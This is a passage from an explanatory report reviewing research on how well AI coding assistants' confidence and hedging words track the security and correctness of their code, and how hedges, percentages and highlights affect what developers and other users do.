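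Running the tests first is good advice anyway. The researchers discarded between 46% and 86% of the programs for failing them. But they had a complete set of tests for every task, and an agent often has to write its own. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that even when an agent ran the right test files and they passed, 28% of its patches were wrong.

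### How often confident answers were insecure

The False Trust rate is the share of all outputs that are insecure despite a confidence of 0.8 or more. In the main results, it averaged 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 17.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 38.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Siddiq and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini's confident outputs were insecure about 33% of the time, but that figure is the share of all outputs that were both confident and insecure. A developer is more likely to want the chance that a confident answer is wrong, which is much higher. Only 14% of the model's programs were secure. Even if the model was confident about all of those, its confident group would contain 33.9 insecure programs for every 14 secure ones, so at least 71% of the group would be insecure. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 86% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

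In their repair results, which cover half of the tasks, the researchers report False Trust rates of 96%, 62% and 100% for the three models before any repair. These are probably shares of the confident outputs. They can't be shares of all outputs, because some of Qwen3-Coder-Next's programs were secure.

All of these rates include programs that don't work, which a developer would often notice. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) counts only programs that pass their functional tests but fail the security check. Those programs are more like the invoice function, which the developer trusts because it runs.

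### Were the models better at judging security than function?

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models judge the security of their code more reliably than they judge whether it works. The ECE for whether the code worked was about 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.77 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. For security it was about 0.41, 0.16 and 0.24. (These security figures come from the table that compares the two kinds of confidence. They are lower than the main results for the same models and method, and the researchers don't explain why.)

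They suggest that security flaws are often visible in the code, while a program can fail for reasons hidden from the model, such as a missing component on the test machine. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the models stated lower confidence about security, and most of the code was insecure. Their average confidence that the code worked was over 90%, when between 14% and 54% of it did. Their average confidence that it was secure was roughly 24% to 54%. Stating 20% for every program would have given a lower security ECE than any of the three models achieved, so their lower error on security is weak evidence that they could recognize their insecure programs.

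An AUROC would have helped to settle this, but Siddiq and colleagues don't report one.

### Higher confidence in patches for real projects

The researchers also gave the models 125 tasks from real projects in C, Java, PHP and Python. In the table of results by language, the average ECE rose to about 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.72 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Their False Trust rates were 83%, 70% and 74%, respectively.

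These tasks differed from the first set in both size and type. Each model received a description of a known vulnerability and relevant parts of the project, and had to write a patch rather than a new feature. The share of secure results was similar to before, at 16%, 11% and 7%, but average stated confidence rose to around 80% or more. A plausible reason is that writing a fix for a named flaw leads a model to predict that the fix will work.

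Many of the patches also prevented the project from building, and the researchers counted all of those as insecure. Among patches that did build, the ECE was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.52 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.52 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is 4, 27 and 10 percentage points higher than in the main results on the short tasks. So the models were still badly overconfident in real projects, but much of the overall increase in ECE came from code that didn't build.

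### Repairs guided by confidence

If low confidence marks risky code, an assistant could use it to decide what to repair. Siddiq and colleagues tried this on the short Python tasks. They used half of the tasks to correct the models' confidence scores, partly by counting risky functions in the code. For the other half, they sent a program back to the model whenever the corrected confidence in its security fell below 50%. They told the model to fix any vulnerabilities and keep the program working, without naming specific flaws, and gave it up to three attempts.

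The repairs succeeded for 1.0% of the flagged programs from GPT-4o-mini, none from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.4% from Qwen3-Coder-Next. They also broke 69%, 7% and 70%, respectively, of the programs that had worked. Overall, the share of GPT-4o-mini's programs that were secure fell from 6.9% to 3.7%.

No model fixed any flaw that required replacing an unsafe function. One such function is in pickle, a Python module for saving and loading data. Loading a pickle file from an attacker can run the attacker's code, so the usual fix is to switch to a simpler format such as JSON. The models kept the unsafe function and added superficial checks around it.

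When the researchers explicitly allowed the models to replace the function, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of these flaws and Gemini 2.0 Flash removed 42%, but at most 4.6% of the repaired programs were both secure and working. Some failures were unavoidable, because switching from pickle to JSON can break tests that expect the old format, but others were trivial. In a further trial, the models saw examples of secure code and removed 61% to 65% of the vulnerabilities, but many of GPT-4o-mini's programs failed because their output lacked a final line break.

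Siddiq and colleagues argue that the confidence scores correctly flagged risky programs and that the models then failed to repair them. The evidence that the scores worked is weak. Between 84% and 94% of the programs in this half of the test were insecure, so most programs flagged at random would also have been insecure.

Newer models do far better when a warning names the flaw. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scanned code while a model was drafting it and inserted a short warning whenever a rule matched. On tasks where two recent open models had introduced vulnerabilities, this raised the share of attempts that were both secure and working from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The researchers had adjusted the rules to suit the test material, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. The contrast with Siddiq and colleagues' results still suggests that a specific warning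 is more useful to a developer or a model than a low confidence score, although the two studies also used different models.

### Newer models are still overconfident about their code

Nobody seems to have repeated Siddiq and colleagues' full test with a frontier model. The closest comparison is about whether code works rather than whether it is secure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote patches for 100 difficult programming tasks, then a second copy of the same model read each patch and estimated its chance of being correct.

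| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The models' AUROC values were low, meaning they could barely tell their good patches from their bad ones. This is more worrying for hedging than their high predictions, because a company can correct predictions that are uniformly too high.

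Good calibration on other questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on code. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which doesn't test coding or security, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's ECE on its own patches was 0.37. The later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.07 on ConfidenceBench, but its calibration on code may not have improved as much.

Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs first. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident in good and bad patches alike, which a statistical correction could also have achieved. Claude's confidence fell more for bad patches than for good ones. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but the sample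 was too small to rule out chance.

*RuleForge* (2026) provides similar evidence from security work. It describes a system in which a model writes rules for detecting attacks on websites. When the model rated its confidence in its own rules, it always answered between 0.7 and 0.9. It was more accurate when estimating how likely a rule was to have a problem than how likely it was to have none. A company that wants answer-level hedges should probably ask the model "How likely is it that this function has a security flaw?" instead of "How confident are you that it is secure?"

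Better models also make calibration easier to achieve and less informative. Rahman and colleagues found that, on 80 tasks, only 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure. Claude Opus 5 could be calibrated on these tasks by stating 94% confidence that each working program was secure, but this wouldn't show which ones were insecure.

### Flaws that models recognize only on review

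A model can write insecure code with high confidence even when it is able to recognize the flaw. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, a model stores passwords with a fast hash function and no salt (a random value that makes identical passwords look different in storage). It can explain the mistake when asked to review the code. But the secure version is rarely among its likely choices while it is writing, so its token probabilities show little uncertainty.

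Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop models from writing insecure code. Han and colleagues describe a model that had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Its reasoning included the need to reject the characters "#" and "?", but its code checked only for slashes and empty prefixes, so a user could enter "evil.com#" and redirect the request to another site. Across six open models from 2026, between 5% and 61% of the working programs were insecure even when the model's reasoning had mentioned security.

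In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) showed five older models 89 vulnerable programs that the models had written. The models recognized 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. The test included no secure programs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool that found the flaws.

Rahman and colleagues measured the same hidden knowledge in a way that allows for this. A model reads the finished program under two instructions, one to fix security problems and one to improve the style. For each token $t$, the researchers compare how willing it is to copy the code unchanged:

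$$d_t = \log p_{\text{style}}(t) - \log p_{\text{security}}(t)$$

A high value means the model would leave the code alone in a style review but change it in a security review. The researchers used each program's highest total for any statement to choose among several attempts at the same task, some secure and some not. This method picked a secure program 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the token probabilities of the model that wrote the code and 54% for a random choice. Asking the same reviewing model whether each program was vulnerable worked equally well.

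Choosing the best of several attempts is easier than deciding whether to hedge a single answer. When Rahman and colleagues compared programs across different tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the insecure programs, with false alarms allowed on 12% of the secure ones. One reason is that some security tests enforce requirements that aren't stated in the task and that no reviewer could infer from the code.

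Models can also be wrong when they dismiss a warning. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of models and tools, which searched a real project for flaws and then rechecked their own findings. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 34.5% of the security findings it kept were false or unconfirmed. Of 1,232 rejected reports, 680 were real, but many of those duplicated findings the model had kept, so the loss was about 10% of the real problems it had found. An assistant that deletes every warning it doubts would hide some real flaws. Showing those warnings and saying they are unconfirmed would be safer.

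### Does confidence track the type of flaw?

If a model were less confident in the domains where its code is less secure, hedging each answer according to its confidence would automatically produce the right differences between domains. Siddiq and colleagues set out to analyse calibration by type of flaw but report no such results. Their 100 tasks cover 45 types, about two per type, so the figures would have been unreliable.

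Rahman and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Among working programs, the type of flaw that a task tests for predicted whether the code was insecure with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the token probabilities of the model that wrote the code. On one of the benchmarks, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The task accounted for 57% of the variation in whether code was insecure, and the choice of model for 6%.

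This supports domain notices, at least over hedges based on token probabilities. A measured failure rate for the type of flaw can be more informative than the model's own uncertainty about its code. The model's uncertainty is more useful for judging whether code works. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.78 by combining token probabilities with checks on whether different attempts behave alike. Those checks help less with security because a model tends to repeat the same omission across attempts.

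There are three reasons not to read too much into the 0.77. The benchmark supplied the type of flaw, whereas an assistant has to guess it from the request. The types are also narrower than domains such as access control. Finally, some types may look risky because of how the tests work. For example, in 98% of the tasks about limiting a program's resource use, the tests checked for a limit that the request never stated.

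Rahman and colleagues didn't ask the writing models to state their confidence, so the comparison doesn't show whether stated confidence follows the type of flaw more closely. Calibration can vary within security. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested an older model on extracting information from reports about attacks, a task that involved no code. The model's ECE was 0.13 for the method of attack and 0.28 for the identification numbers of vulnerabilities.

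A model's estimates of whether code is vulnerable can even be backwards. Rahman and colleagues had one model estimate the chance that other models' programs were vulnerable. When they compared programs from different tasks, its AUROC was 0.09 for checking digital signatures and 0.11 for cross-site request forgery. This means that in about nine out of ten pairs, the model rated the secure program as more likely to be vulnerable than the insecure one. Differences between the tests for each task may explain some of this. A company that had measured the reversal could correct for it, but a model that hedged based only on its own estimates would put most of its warnings on the wrong programs.

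## Do hedging words mean the same from one domain to another?

A model with a good estimate of its code's security still has to convey that estimate to the developer. Most hedges do this with words such as "probably" or "I think", and developers learn from experience how far to trust those words. If a model attaches "this is probably secure" to sound answers on cryptography and shaky ones on access control, that experience will mislead developers when the subject changes.

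### What "probably" stands for

If a model always wrote "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", it would do little harm, because a developer or a program could learn the translation. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedging words this consistently.

For each hedging phrase, they calculated the marker internal confidence, which is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that phrase. For a phrase $E$ and a set of questions $D$,

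$$\text{MIC}_{E,D} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ contains } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

Here $S$ is the number of sentences containing the phrase in the model's answers to $D$, and $\text{conf}(s)$ is the model's confidence in sentence $s$. Like Liu, Yona and colleagues, they measured confidence by agreement among 20 repeated answers.

Suppose an assistant often writes "this is probably secure". When it writes this about cryptography, an average of 18 out of 20 repeated answers agree, so "probably" has a marker internal confidence of 0.9. For access control, an average of only 12 out of 20 agree, so its marker internal confidence there is 0.6. The assistant now writes "probably" about three new access-control functions, where its confidence is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who predicts 0.6 each time is wrong by an average of 0.07, while someone who learned the phrase from cryptography and predicts 0.9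 is wrong by an average of 0.3.

If these figures also matched the share of functions that are secure, the mistake would affect which functions the developer checks. The 30-minute check finds 80% of flaws, so when a function has a 90% chance of being secure, it is worth checking if a missed flaw would mean losing more than 375 minutes. At 60%, the threshold is 94 minutes. A developer who takes "probably" to mean 90% in both domains would skip worthwhile checks on access control when the loss would be between 94 and 375 minutes.

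### Results from 11 sets of questions

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, telling them to answer briefly and use at most one hedging phrase per sentence. They then predicted each model's confidence from the average confidence for each phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 when those averages came from the same set of questions and 0.26 when they came from a different set. The error rose from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it also rose for every other model.

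The table shows the marker internal confidence of four phrases for Qwen3-32B, an open model. SimpleQA consists of difficult factual questions, HaluEval of questions about whether a response contains invented claims, and SciQ of science exam questions.

| Phrase | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
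| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The topic often affected Qwen3-32B's confidence more than the hedging word did. Its confidence was much higher when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" about difficult facts. On HaluEval, the phrases separated stronger answers from weaker ones, but on SimpleQA, "might" accompanied slightly higher confidence than "probably".

For several models, including GPT-5, the same hedging phrase tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate. Hedging words may therefore be a little like "expensive", which implies a higher price for a car than for a coffee. If this carries over to security, "probably" would indicate lower confidence in the domains where the assistant is weakest, and readers couldn't tell this from the wording.

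The confidence levels associated with the phrases also fell in a narrow range. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was only about 16% of the average for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes Gemini's small error across sets less impressive, because phrases that all go with nearly the same confidence are easy to translate from one subject to another but give the developer very little information. A prompt saying that the model had excellent awareness of its own uncertainty narrowed the range further in all four models Liu and Cohan tried it on.

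For most models, the dependable signal was whether they hedged at all, and the choice between "likely" and "possibly" added little. Liu and Cohan compared the rankings of phrases from different sets, where an average correlation of 1 means the same order every time. When they counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own, the correlation was 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash. When they left it out, the correlations fell to 0.33 and 0.03. Llama 3.3 and one small Qwen model still kept their rankings.

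Most of the 11 sets test general knowledge, science, reading or common sense, and none is devoted to code or security. One, the exam collection MMLU, includes computer security among its 57 subjects, but Liu and Cohan treat the collection as a single set. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so a coding agent that reasons before answering might use hedging words differently.

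### From consistency to accuracy

Marker internal confidence measures a model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They tested seven models, most of them small and all now old, on seven question sets, including medicine and law but not security. For each phrase, they calculated the share of answers containing it that were right, then used that share as the confidence for new answers with the same phrase. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and 18 when they came from a different one.

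The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and those numbers had an average error of 17 points. Phrases were more accurate than numbers within a subject and slightly less accurate across subjects. The comparison favours the phrases, because the researchers used graded answers to assign each phrase a probability but took the numbers as the models gave them. GPT-4o's uncorrected numbers had an error of less than 8 points, lower than the error for its phrases within a single subject.

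### Hedges change with the role and the subject

A model's hedges depend on the role it is given as well as on its uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to several commercial models in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. With a neutral prompt, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played citizens addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. Their calibration also varied greatly between roles. A company that tells its coding assistant to act as a senior security engineer could therefore change how reliable the assistant's hedges are without changing its code.

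Changing the subject of exam questions had a similar effect. The same model switched between words and numbers, and its calibration rose and fell. Ulmer and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because hedging words are more common in some kinds of writing than in others. They found that phrases common in news articles, research papers, books and online comments also tended to be common in the models' answers, though they couldn't confirm that the models had learned from those texts. A model that learned cryptography mostly from textbooks and access control mostly from forum posts could hedge differently on each.

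### How people and models read probability words

The developer also has to interpret the phrase. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and most of their numbers were close. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People also disagree widely with one another about that word.

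Apart from fixed points such as "certain", the models tended to give the words higher probabilities than people did, so a developer will tend to take a word to mean a lower probability than the model would. "This is probably secure" will then make the developer a little too cautious, while "a leak is unlikely" will make them a little too relaxed. An assistant that must use words would do better to hedge the claim that the code is secure than to call a flaw unlikely.

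Context changes people's readings too. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though both conditions were equally common. "A data leak is possible" may likewise sound more probable than "a display error is possible". In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that the probabilities models assign to hedging words also shift when a prompt mentions gendered roles or is written in Chinese.

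Petridis and colleagues gave models a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5's answers differed from the original number by only 4.6 percentage points on average. Yet its confidence was very hard to predict from its phrases when the subject changed. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-5 has less trouble with what the phrases mean than with matching them to its confidence in its own answers.

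The mismatch is larger when researchers compare people's readings with how often a model is right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a score to each phrase to best predict which of a model's answers were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" scored 0.36, while people read it as 0.85. "I think" scored 0.71, so it was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". These scores shouldn't be taken as accuracy rates. They run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests the researchers rescaled them. It is also hard to believe that every answer containing "likely" was wrong.

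### Numbers, fixed phrases or a table for each domain

A company that wants its assistant's hedges to mean the same thing everywhere has several options.

An assistant could state a number, which leaves less room for interpretation than a word. The evidence on whether numbers are better calibrated than words is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told models to hedge when unsure and used people's ratings to convert the hedges into numbers. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions.

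| Questions | ECE, hedges | ECE, stated numbers | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

On two of the sets, the hedges were better calibrated, but the numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That favours numbers, because poor calibration is easier to correct than poor separation.

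A developer might take "62%" for a measurement and think it more precise than it is, and some people find percentages hard to use. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat round numbers as approximate, so "about 60%" would be more honest. Percentages would also still need correcting in each domain.

A second option is a small fixed vocabulary in which each phrase has a published probability range. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models can keep to one. They gave nine models lists of probability estimates for events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights, and had them describe each list with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same list, was barely affected by the subject, and scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching stronger phrases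 to higher probabilities. Most of the other models scored much lower, and their scores changed with the subject.

The models also had to describe how certain each estimate was, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, or 0.57 with a different measure of certainty. It could tell a 60% chance from a 90% chance, but it was poor at describing whether the 60% was a firm estimate or a rough one. For the invoice function, an estimate would be firm if the model had read the whole application and rough if it had seen only one file.

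A few lines of ordinary software can turn a probability of 0.6 into the same phrase every time, so there is little reason to leave this translation to the model. The software costs almost nothing to run, but it can't correct a bad estimate, and a fixed vocabulary loses detail, since 62% and 78% might both become "likely". Developers must also learn the range each phrase covers, or they will interpret the phrases in their own way.

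The remaining option is to let the model hedge in its own words and measure how often its answers are correct when it uses each phrase in each domain. In tests by Liu, Zong and colleagues, taking these rates from the same subject as the questions, rather than a different one, roughly halved the calibration error. But a company needs about 370 graded answers to measure one rate near 60% to within five percentage points. Five phrases in four security domains would require 20 such rates, or more than 7,000 graded answers for each new version of the model. Grading each answer would take an exploit test or an expert review, and the model might use some phrases too rarely to measure.

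Duan and colleagues reduce the amount of data they need by nudging similar phrases towards similar scores. This is risky because their method judges similarity by short overlapping sequences, apparently of letters, which makes "likely" and "unlikely" look similar. More data still helped. When they raised the number of graded answers from 100 to 500, the AUROC rose from about 0.52 to 0.60, which is still weak.

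Combining the options would take less work than measuring a separate rate for every phrase, because each security domain would need only one Platt scaling curve. The model would give a number that the developer never sees. Software would correct it with the domain's curve, then print a standard phrase with a rounded figure. In the invented example, the cryptographic function would be labelled "very likely secure (about 90%)" and the access-control function "more likely secure than not (about 60%)", provided that graded answers supported those figures. The company would also have to stop the model from adding its own "probably" elsewhere in the reply, or the developer would have two scales to interpret.

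## Do hedges change what users do?

Even a well-worded hedge on the invoice function is useless if the developer reads it and ships the code unchanged. In experiments, verbal hedges make people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers, but they still accept about half of the hedged ones. Some other ways of showing uncertainty make people agree with an AI more or check it less. Most of this research used medical or trivia questions. The one experiment with programmers measured whether their code worked, not whether it was secure.

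### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues' experiment, which found a gap between people's trust ratings and their behaviour, also compared two kinds of hedge. One group saw AI answers with no hedges. In two other groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. Everyone answered the same eight medical questions and could search the web.

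The AI was right on four of the eight questions. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. People without AI got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges undid most of the drop in accuracy that this unreliable assistant caused.

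The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

| Group and type of answer | Matched when the AI was right | Matched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
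| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect, but on the answers that carried a hedge, impersonal wording reduced acceptance more, for both right and wrong answers. First-person hedges seem to have had a wider effect, because people who saw them also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge (56%, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge).

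Perhaps people took "I'm not sure" as a statement about the AI in general. When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. This analysis was exploratory, and the differences could partly be due to chance. If the pattern holds for code, "I'm not sure this is secure" might lead a developer to check the next function more carefully too.

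Hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But a few participants thought the AI hedged to avoid liability, or because its makers had programmed it not to give medical advice without a caveat. A developer could easily read a notice above every access-control function the same way.

### When a hedge does more good than harm

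A hedge helps when it leads someone to reject a wrong answer and does harm when it leads them to reject a right one. Suppose that hedging raises users' accuracy by $a$ percentage points on the AI's wrong answers and lowers it by $b$ points on its right ones. If a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, hedging all of them improves accuracy overall when

$$w\,a > (1-w)\,b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

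In Kim and colleagues' results, comparing hedged with unhedged answers in the same group gives $a = 8.4$ and $b = 3.0$ for first-person hedges, so these hedges help if more than 26% of answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, $a = 15.2$ and $b = 11.7$, so the threshold is 43%. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, which is above both thresholds and explains why even random hedges were useful.

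The next table applies these effects to the failure rates from the earlier examples (13% in a strong security domain and 85% in a weak one), assuming the assistant gives the same number of answers in each.

| Where the assistant hedges | Change in accuracy, first-person | Change in accuracy, impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| Strong domain, for answers in that domain | −1.5 points | −8.2 points |
| Weak domain, for answers in that domain | +6.7 points | +11.2 points |
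| Both domains, for all answers | +2.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Weak domain only, for all answers | +3.3 points | +5.6 points |

Hedging only in the weak domain gives the best result with either wording, although with first-person hedges it is only slightly better than hedging everywhere. This supports hedging differently by domain, but the evidence comes from laypeople who answered medical questions in a single session. Developers may react more strongly to hedges because they can test the code, or less strongly because they have deadlines.

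The calculation also treats both mistakes as equally bad. Shipping an invoice function that leaks customers' data is much worse than doubting a sound one. If it is ten times as bad, the thresholds fall to about 3% for first-person hedges and 7% for impersonal ones, and hedging is worthwhile in both domains.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

Supporters of answer-level hedging want hedges that carry information, unlike the random ones in that experiment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can use such information by asking 301 participants to estimate the probability that a model's answers to exam or trivia questions were right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all now old.

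People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about the models' reliability.

Other participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected their estimates, whichever model wrote the answer. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

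UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the research implies that participants saw wording matched to the model's confidence, but the researchers did the matching afterwards. No participant used an assistant whose hedges were consistently informative, so none had a chance to learn that the hedges were worth heeding. Such an assistant could have a larger effect.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers agreed with the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Even in the matched cases, their accuracy did not improve. They had a better idea of which answers to doubt but did not know the correct ones.

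Developers are in a stronger position when they can settle a doubt by testing the code, so a hedge should tell them how.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it. An assistant that follows "I'm not sure" with four paragraphs on the design of its function could weaken that warning. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than others, but the study did not test experts.

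### Percentages and highlighted words

An assistant can show its uncertainty about parts of an answer instead of hedging the whole. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested ways of doing this in an experiment modelled on Kim and colleagues'. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and an AI that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

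| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading increased agreement with the AI by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people trusted it more but were no better at telling when it was right. Some participants called the shading "visual noise".

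The reasoning diagram had a different side effect. People who saw it clicked on the AI's sources 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 times for people who saw no uncertainty. Web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25 per question. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. An assistant that lists its reasoning about who may open an invoice, with a percentage beside each step, might likewise discourage the developer from testing access with a second account.

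These results are less encouraging than Kim and colleagues' for several possible reasons. The model's confidence percentages were often too high, which may have reassured people about wrong answers. The participants were also more sceptical. Without hedges, they agreed with the AI 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the earlier experiment, so there was less overreliance to correct. Each display also used a different method to estimate confidence, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between them.

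### Highlights in code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to security advice. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, with ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on the pieces of code that Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on the pieces that other programmers would probably edit.

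Highlighting improbable code did not help programmers. They finished in 9.6 minutes on average with these highlights and 9.3 minutes with no highlights. The highlights often marked harmless choices, such as the name of a new variable, where the model had many reasonable options.

Highlights of likely edits were more useful. Programmers took 8.6 minutes on average, significantly less than with the other highlights, though the reduction compared with no highlights narrowly missed statistical significance. They changed or removed about 65% of the highlighted code, compared with 47% of the same code when it had no highlight. Their code passed 50% of the tests, compared with 38% without highlights, but the study had so few participants that this difference could be due to chance.

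This was close to a best case, because the researchers predicted the edits by having nine other programmers correct the same programs, then highlighted whatever most of them had changed. A company could instead train a model on its users' edits, but the model would learn only about mistakes that users notice. If developers regularly ship invoice functions without an ownership check, the model will learn that the code needs no change.

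Highlights also work poorly for missing code, because there is nothing on the screen to mark. One of the programs contained a stray "0" and lacked the code for a special case. The useful highlight marked the "0", and deleting it was enough to pass every test. Eight of the 30 programmers submitted the program without handling the special case, including three of the nine who had seen that highlight. Those three finished faster than the other five. The numbers are tiny, but a missing ownership check poses the same danger. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a note in the margin where code may be missing.

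In interviews, the programmers mostly disliked the idea of a single score for a whole program. One said, "if it is not 100 percent correct, we still need to debug it". The same complaint applies to "I think there's about a 40% chance that this function is secure", and even more to a domain notice. Many wanted to know why the AI was uncertain, and a specific warning can include the reason.

### Hedges and warnings that people see often

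In most of these experiments, people saw a handful of hedges in under an hour. A developer who uses an assistant every day could see thousands and may stop noticing them.

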